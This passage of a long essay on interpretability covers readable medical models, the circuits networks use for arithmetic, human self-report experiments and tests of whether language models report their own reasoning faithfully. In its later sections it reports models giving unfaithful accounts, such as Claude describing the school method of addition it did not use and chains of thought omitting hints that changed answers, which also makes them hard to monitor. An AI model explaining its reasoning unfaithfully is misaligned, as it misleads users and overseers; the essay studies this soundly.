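A model that is accurate on past records can also contain a dangerous mistake. Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example in 2015, which Nautilus retells. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The team had also trained a program that produced readable rules, and one of those rules would have sent patients with asthma home.

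Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital had a policy of sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications. The rule that asthma lowers the risk was therefore true of the records, but using it to decide treatment would have been dangerous because it would have removed the care that made it true. Testing the models on more of the hospital's patients would not have exposed the mistake, since those patients had received the same care.

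Caruana and colleagues reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern. This is very likely, but the rules could not prove it, because they were a separate model trained on the same patients, not a translation of the networks. Readers also had to know about asthma to see that the rule was wrong. Someone without medical training could have checked it against the records and found no problem.

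Caruana's team then used a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact about a patient, plus a few for pairs of facts. They reported that it was about as accurate as the best unreadable methods they tried. Doctors could see from the asthma curve that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and they could correct the curve without retraining the rest of the model. Nobody can make the same kind of correction to a neural network without knowing which of its weights encode the pattern.

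## Whether the workings found inside neural networks are rules

Translating a network's weights into if-then rules gives an exact description, but usually one too long to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for the steps a trained network uses to produce its answers, and try to describe them in a few lines. Many of them study addition because nobody disputes its rule, which lets them compare a network's steps with the column-and-carry method taught in school.

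### Changing one value at a time

In the basic experiment, researchers copy an internal value from one case into another, as He and colleagues did with their odd-or-even networks. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 35, units A and B of the loan network give 15 and 10, and the network refuses her. For an applicant with an income of 90 and a debt of 30, the units give 50 and 0, and the network lends. If a researcher runs the first applicant through the network again but replaces unit A's value with the second applicant's 50, the output becomes 50 − 10 − 20 = 20, and the network lends. Replacing only unit B's value with the second applicant's 0 gives 15 − 0 − 20 = −5, which is still a refusal. The difference between the two decisions therefore comes mainly from unit A.

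In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They gave it a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output for "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the model should become less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. They repeated this for each component and averaged the effects over many problems. The circuit is the set of components with the largest average effects.

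They then tested the circuit by replacing every component outside it with that component's average value over all the arithmetic problems. The circuit alone preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by how strongly the model favoured the right answer. This figure covers only problems the model already got right, with numbers no larger than 1,000.

These experiments show that a circuit helps produce the output, so whatever rule it carries out guides the model rather than merely fitting its answers. Identifying that rule takes further work.

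### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues give the most complete account of a network's arithmetic in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on modular addition, in which totals start again from 0 when they reach a set number, here 113. A clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

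The trained network treats each number as an angle. On an ordinary clock, 10 o'clock is at 300° and three hours is a turn of 90°. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 o'clock plus three hours, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The angle with that cosine and sine is 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Without working out the angle itself, the network gives each possible answer, at angle z, a score of cos(x + y − z), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

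On a single dial of 113 numbers, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the ones next to it 0.998. The network avoids such close scores by using five dials at once. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places round the first dial, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. The table shows the scores for 70 + 60, which is 130, or 17 after subtracting 113. It weights the five dials equally, which is only roughly what the network does.

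| Possible answer | 14 places | 35 places | 41 places | 42 places | 52 places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The first dial hardly distinguishes 33 from 17, but the third and fifth do. Of the 112 wrong answers, 33 and 1 have the highest totals, each about half that of the right answer.

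Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that a sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five dials made the network's predictions much worse, and removing all five reduced it to guessing. When they removed everything except the five dials, a standard measure of its error fell by 70 per cent. The formula therefore does the task slightly better than the network it describes, just as Goldberg's formulas did slightly better than the clinicians they described.

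They also followed the network through training. It soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, as if it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100 per cent. The dials had started forming thousands of passes earlier, alongside the memorised answers. The sudden improvement came when the training program, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers. Until then, the network's answers alone would have suggested that it had no general rule, although it was already forming one.

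### A second procedure on the same circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network with a slightly different design also places numbers on circles but combines them differently. They call Nanda's procedure the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

On an ordinary clock face, the Pizza procedure uses the point halfway between two numbers on the rim. For 1 and 3, this point lies towards 2. For 12 and 4, it also lies towards 2 but nearer the centre. For 10 and 6, it lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and their halfway points lie on the same line through the centre. The network only has to identify this line, and it does not have to multiply its two inputs together as it would in the Clock procedure.

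The procedure fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers on the dial, as in Zhong's experiments, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close cause errors. The network reduces these errors by using several circles that place different numbers opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, whereas a Clock network with three got every sum right. The Pizza formula also explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

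Other researchers doubt that these are two procedures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, treated all the units that work on one circle as a group. They concluded from hundreds of circuits that both designs use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, an even number from 0 to 9 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. Each circle in the network similarly rules out some answers. The dispute seems to be partly about how much detail counts as part of the procedure, since two networks could narrow down the answer in the same way but do the arithmetic for each circle differently.

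A network trained on ordinary addition also departs from the method taught in school. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a small transformer handled the digit positions in parallel, using different algorithms for different positions. They also identified a rare kind of sum on which it did badly, and explained why.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from general text. To find out how Llama3-8B does arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most important hidden units in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 for each of the four basic operations. They plotted when each unit was active and which answers it made more likely. For subtraction, one unit was active when the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even or when a number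 left a certain remainder when divided.

Suppose three units respond to 226 − 68. One boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 120 to 165, and the third boosts results ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three. No unit calculates 226 − 68, and any of them could be slightly unreliable without changing the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the order of the units does not matter.

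The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important units to a type of heuristic that a person could recognise. They counted a unit as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with the problems that the heuristic should cover. When they switched off all the units of one type, accuracy on the problems that type covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell much less. They found similar results in three other models, including one with 70 billion weights.

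The model's mistakes were harder to explain. Problems it got wrong had, on average, slightly more relevant heuristics than those it got right, but the heuristics favoured the right answer less strongly. Nikankin and colleagues add that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the model. They also studied models that receive a number such as 226 as a single symbol, rather than as the separate digits a child uses to add in columns.

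### What a model did with 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and arrives at "about 92".
2. The other finds the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "ends in 5".

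The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The second path relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, which many people also use, but the first path is unlike anything in the school method.

When Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but it is not the one they had traced. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to find its own way of producing answers. In Quine's terms, the rule for carrying fits the model's answer without guiding it, at least in the part of the computation that the researchers could trace.

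A typical unit in a language model takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to label. The researchers therefore used a method that *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features" that are each active on relatively few inputs and often match a recognisable concept. They then traced the circuit in this substitute. Because the substitute can reach the same output as the original model through different steps, they tested their conclusions on the original.

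One of these tests used a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active here too, though the text doesn't mention addition. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature carries out a small general rule rather than storing the answer to one particular sum.

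Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even for those they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic reports that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words.

### Six months after August

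In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for days of the week, hours and plain sums. Although language models place the months on a circle internally, Llama-3.1-8B does not get the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

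To show this, they copied internal values from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem. In more than 60 per cent of trials with months, the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. When they copied values from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February".

In the layer where the model adds, most of the adding depends on 28 hidden units, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. These units fall into groups that each track the remainder when the sum is divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For a sum of 14, the group for 2 registers a remainder of 0 and the group for 5 registers a remainder of 4. When Feucht and colleagues switched off all 28 units, the model's accuracy at addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they kept these units and switched off all the others in the layer, accuracy fell only to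 86 per cent, mostly because of errors on sums with two large numbers.

The account also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. For example, the model answers incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal values from months questions it had answered incorrectly and copied them into an addition problem. In 63 per cent of these trials, the model then produced the right sum, which is 30 for the October question. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns totals into months, and they studied only one model.

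### Whether these workings are rules

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found is a hard rule, even though it adds numbers by multiplying cosines, which is not how children are taught to add. A few formulas and five numbers determine the answer to every sum from 0 + 0 to 112 + 112, and the experiments show that the network's output depends on these formulas.

The heuristics in Llama3-8B are harder to classify. A hard rule fixes an answer, but a unit that favours results between 150 and 180 only raises their scores, and other units can outweigh it. All the units together, with their exact strengths, do fix an answer every time, but that answer is sometimes wrong, and a person could not use a list of thousands of such units. Smolensky's network similarly agreed with Ohm's law under good conditions, although the law was not stored in it.

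Claude's method could be stated as a short rule: estimate the size, work out the last digit, and choose the number that fits both. This rule is accurate and more informative than the model's own account, but it does not settle every case. If the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 92, the rule gives 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. But an estimate of 90 is equally close to both, and we would have to examine the weights to find out which the model would choose.

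The level of description also matters. Nikankin's and Feucht's groups studied closely related versions of Llama, but Nikankin's found a bag of heuristics and Feucht's found a single addition mechanism with interlocking parts. These findings are closer than they sound, because a unit that responds to even numbers is a heuristic when considered alone but part of a base-10 procedure when considered with the units that track the other remainders. Nikankin and colleagues accepted that such repeating features play a part in arithmetic, but thought they were only part of a more complex mechanism.

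These results give mixed support to the view that decisions follow regularities nobody can state. The small network's regularity seemed unreadable until Nanda and colleagues wrote it down. Researchers have stated parts of the regularity in the language models, but the only full account is still their weights. These language models date from 2024 or earlier and answered short questions without writing out their reasoning. A newer model that writes out each carry, or runs a calculator program, may follow the school method openly.

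### The conjecture that explanations exist to be found

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Under this conjecture, people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise, that is, succeed on cases outside their training data.

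The argument starts from patterns in the world that the data describe. The positions of a swinging pendulum could fill a book, but one equation and a starting point reproduce them all. Data with such patterns can be compressed, and a network that handles new cases well must have picked up some of the patterns. Its internal steps are therefore a kind of explanation, which researchers can try to extract. On this account, an explanation succeeds if its intermediate steps match the network's. Matching the outputs is not enough, so the model's description of carrying the 1 would fail.

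Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that compressing something is different from understanding it. A compressed file is shorter than the original but no easier to follow, and a network might likewise capture the patterns in its data in a compact form that no person could ever grasp. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics, and they limit the conjecture to what networks learn when they generalise. The heuristics in Llama3-8B are a borderline case, since they work on many problems but not all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has a single underlying explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the many rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one small network.

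A recent result on multiplication supports the optimists. Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular multiplication had found all the possible frequencies in use rather than a few, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those analyses used the wrong mathematical tool. Replacing each number with an exponent turns multiplication into addition. On a dial with 7 places, for example, 6 can be replaced with the exponent 3, because 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, and 4 can be replaced with the exponent 4, because 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 leaves 4. To multiply 6 by 4, add the exponents to get 7. The answer is 3, because 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 leaves 3, as does 6 × 4 = 24. When the analysis used exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents on a clock.

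So a network that looks unreadable may only need a better notation, just as two rules comparing income with a multiple of debt replaced the loan network's long list of thresholds. But this makes the conjecture hard to refute, because an optimist can always blame a failure on the notation. The successes also come mostly from tasks that people already understood. Researchers recognised the cosines because they knew trigonometry, and they also knew the right answers. They have no comparable theory for interpreting a model when it judges that an apology sounds insincere.

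### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network so that its circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

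One circuit closes quotations in the programming language Python, where the closing mark must match the opening mark, single or double. One unit detects a quotation mark of either type, and another indicates which type it is. An attention head finds the position the first unit marked and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This is a short hard rule that a person can read directly from the network's connections.

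Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, whereas a programmer would count the brackets. Gao and colleagues could read this rule well enough to see when it would fail. They realised that a long list would dilute the average and could make the network leave out a bracket, and their tests confirmed it.

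Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models gave a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers could not yet keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the 8 billion weights of Llama3-8B. They therefore also tried linking a sparse network to an existing ordinary one, so that changing a readable unit in the first would produce a corresponding change in the second, but their results were preliminary.

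## Whether people and models can report why they decided

The simplest way to find out why someone made a decision is to ask. The answer is a self-report, and it is faithful if it names what produced the decision. Claude's report that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 was unfaithful, because researchers had traced different steps. If Dhami's tree is right, the magistrates' report that they reviewed all the evidence was also unfaithful. To find out how often self-reports are unfaithful, researchers need to know what caused a decision without relying on the report.

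### Four identical pairs of stockings

In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Because the pairs were identical, any reason that cited their quality was false. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

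In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

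Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than looking inward and observing a cause. In one example, from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he brushed against one cord and set it swinging. Most then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when pressed. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

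Polanyi had argued that people know more than they can tell. Nisbett and Wilson added that people sometimes tell more than they can know.

These experiments establish causes by comparing groups, which leaves some doubt about any one person. If the word list raised "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway. A student who credited her mother's detergent may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish, and that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They were not much good at this. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and several they expected to be harmless did.)

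### Comparing a report with an outsider's guess

A report can be correct without drawing on any private knowledge. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may just be stating why people generally enjoy parties. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five facts across the files, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant in four ways and then estimated how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people, the observers, never saw a file and only guessed how facts of that kind would influence them.

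The actual effect of a fact was the difference in average ratings between women whose files included it and women whose files did not. The table shows how closely the women's reports correlated with these effects and with the observers' guesses.

| Rating | Reports and actual effects | Reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
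| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were very accurate about their intelligence ratings, which everyone knows should depend on grades, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other ratings, both groups were wrong in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider given a general description of the case. The test is demanding but fair, and it applies equally well to machines.

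The low correlations are weak evidence because each appears to rest on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. With five pairs, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.85 to 0.91. Critics who reanalysed the data with different statistics concluded that the women had some access to the causes of their judgments.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. The researchers knew which face each person had chosen, so they did not need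 to compare groups.

People pointed out the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Counting everything they said in an interview afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Most then explained the choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as the dark hair of a woman swapped for a blonde. Three raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the reasons for swapped and unswapped choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. A few people gave reasons that fitted only the original face.

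Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) reproduced it with people tasting jam and tea, who detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people in Singapore, working at a computer, noticed 16.9 per cent of the swaps at the time.

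But people may notice a swap without mentioning it. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* pointed out about 10 per cent of swaps at the time but more than half afterwards. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4 per cent of the swaps as they happened. The researchers then told them about the swaps, gave them a sheet showing all the pairs, and asked them to pick the ones they thought were affected. Together, the two kinds of report covered 92.1 per cent of the swaps, and people rarely picked an unaffected pair.

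Ten of the 41 had said nothing during the experiment, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 swaps out of eight. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at unswapped ones, even when the participants did not object.

These results show that a low rate of complaints is poor evidence that people missed the swaps. They do not show that people in the original study noticed nine swaps in ten, because Grassi and colleagues used no conjuring, showed each picture for five seconds and made more swaps, all of which gave participants more reason to become suspicious. The finding about self-reports still holds, since eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. A person can know what she chose and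 still explain a different choice fluently and confidently when she thinks the situation calls for it.

Choice blindness experiments also do not show whether people explain their real choices truthfully. Participants gave similar-sounding reasons for swapped and unswapped choices, perhaps because they invented both or because invented reasons closely resemble true ones.

### When people report accurately

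Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about causes that are both noticeable and plausible, and to be less accurate the longer they waited before reporting. They accepted that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them during a decision or coached them beforehand. Their experiments showed only that people lacked enough access to their own mental processes to answer accurately when asked seconds or minutes later.

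*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Adam Morris and colleagues (2025), tests people under conditions more favourable to accurate self-report. When someone chooses between options that differ in several listed features, a researcher can fit a weighted score to her choices, much as Goldberg did for clinicians, and compare its weights with the ones she reports. The average correlation between fitted and reported weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used, including whether they had ignored some features. This was two to three times the proportion expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their weights.

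The two sets of results are compatible. Someone comparing flats by rent and floor area is looking at the causes of her decision and expects them to matter. Someone choosing between stockings on a table can also see the order they are in, but it does not occur to her that the order could affect her judgment.

Fitted weights are an imperfect standard for checking people's reports, because the fitted score may be paramorphic in Hoffman's sense, meaning that it predicts a person's decisions without describing how she made them. If her reported weights agree with the fitted ones, she has described her policy correctly, but she may not have decided by adding up weighted features. The questions about method partly test whether she did.

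### Hints that change a model's answer

Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers may take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test whether it is one by adding an influence that the model ought to mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) describes this method.

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask it again, this time telling it in an added opening sentence that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They pick D at random from the options the model did not choose. If the model switches to D, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If the model argues for D only from the facts of the question, its explanation omits what changed its answer, just as the shopper's explanation omitted position.

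Researchers have to compare groups of people because nobody can face the same question twice as if for the first time. A model can, so researchers can test what influenced a particular answer. Some answers will still change by chance, because most models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model changes its answer 9 per cent of the time when researchers simply repeat a question with four options. If those changes are spread evenly over the other three options, about 3 per cent of its answers would change to D without any hint. If it switches to D in 30 per cent of cases with the hint, roughly a tenth of those switches probably had nothing to do with the hint.

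*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* also argues that a missing hint doesn't prove the whole explanation false. A chain of thought may describe steps the model really took and leave out the hint, just as a driver can truthfully explain her route without mentioning that a passenger suggested it. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence, so searching the text for the word "professor" can mislead about whether the hint affected the answer. The objection is a good one, but a user would still want to know that the answer would have been different without the hint.

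Other tests alter the reasoning itself. Earlier studies surveyed in *Lie to Me* (2026) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. If a model gives the same answer after a step is corrupted, that step probably did not produce the answer. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single figure describes how faithful models are. In tests with hints, three reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but this comparison used only hints that invite a model to agree with someone. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because they leave key factors out of their reasoning.

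### Models that report their own weights

Hint tests show whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, but not whether it could report one if asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to report such influences.

The researchers first gave the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. They assigned each feature a random weight between −100 and 100, and each character picked whichever option had the higher weighted score. They trained the models on 50 of each character's choices but never showed them the weights.

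They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely adopted the preferences. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature, in separate conversations where the models could not see their earlier choices.

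Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights more accurately. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models' reports of preferences they already had, for characters whose choices had not been part of any training. The table shows correlations between the reported weights and those fitted to the models' choices.

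| Model | Preferences | Before training in reporting | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Instilled by the researchers | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instilled by the researchers | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Already present | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Already present | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in its weights before training and 55 per cent after. The trained models fall within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people.

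The reports in the first two rows also pass a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. The researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices. Their answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports could not have come from common sense about flats. The last two rows are harder to interpret because a model's existing idea of which cereal a character would like presumably comes from common beliefs, so another model might have guessed it.

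Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. The same training that made a model choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without the descriptions drawing on the process that produced the choices. In Quine's terms, the reported weights fit the choices but may not guide them.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked models' reports against their internal workings instead of their choices. They trained models to describe what information an internal feature carries, how changes to internal values affect the output, and which words in a question influence the answer. They took the correct answers from existing interpretability methods. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could describe new cases. A model trained to explain itself generally did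 better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable. Nisbett and Wilson asked for this comparison, and the result suggests that some of the accuracy comes from access that an outsider lacks. However, the answers used to train and test the models are only as accurate as the interpretability methods, and a model could learn to reproduce those methods' mistakes.

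### Planted thoughts

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the internal state they ask about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found the pattern of internal values that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then told a model that someone might inject "thoughts" into its processing, added the pattern in only some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

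In some of the trials with a planted concept, models recognised that it was there and named it. Claude Opus 4.1 did so immediately, before it had written anything about the concept. The timing matters because a model can read its own earlier words. If a planted concept makes it write about shouting, it can infer from that text that something is wrong, as an observer could. A model that reports the concept before writing about it must be relying on something else.

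The trials with nothing planted are also essential. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar set-up and tells the model that half the trials contain an injected thought. A model that always claimed to detect one would be right half the time without detecting anything. The model must therefore also say what the thought was about, and a second language model grades whether the answer names the planted word or something close to it.

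A model can correctly detect a planted concept and still invent details about it. In the capital-letters example, Claude described the thought as "overly intense" and said that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that these descriptions may be embellishments prompted by the wording of the question. Only the concept's presence and name can be checked against what he planted. Models detect planted concepts only some of the time, so a model's denial is weak evidence that no concept is there.

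### Which internal states a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the difference between internal states that a model can report and those it cannot. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the direction of change in the model's internal values that, averaged over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at any moment, so researchers can list the corresponding words to see what the model is ready to talk about.

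When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared on this list before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly built into their method, because they chose the directions for their effect on words. In a more informative experiment, they recorded the model's whole internal pattern for a concept and split it into a part made of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variation. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. The remainder's effect disappeared when they prevented it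 from influencing the first part later in the computation. So the model cannot directly report most of what it represents about a concept.

The model can also use information when the word for it is not active. Sonnet 4.5 supplied an adjective where a passage required one, although "adjective" was not among its active words. When the researchers asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" became active while the model was processing the same passage. Hayek's example of children who speak grammatically but cannot state a rule of grammar is similar, except that the children may have no label to bring to mind. A similar gap between using information and naming it may explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition instead of the method it used, although nobody has tested this.

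In one of the planted-thought experiments, the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by claiming to have detected a thought, though they had planted none. Its most likely next word was "elephant", and they found that this concept was already active while the model read the question. Its report would have been right that the concept was present but wrong that it had been planted.

The method covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it an incomplete picture of what the model can report. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The study received some outside scrutiny while it was under way. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* that it changed partly in response to their questions. The idea of a workspace, a store of information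 that many parts of the brain can use at once, comes from their field.

### Whether the same standard should apply to both

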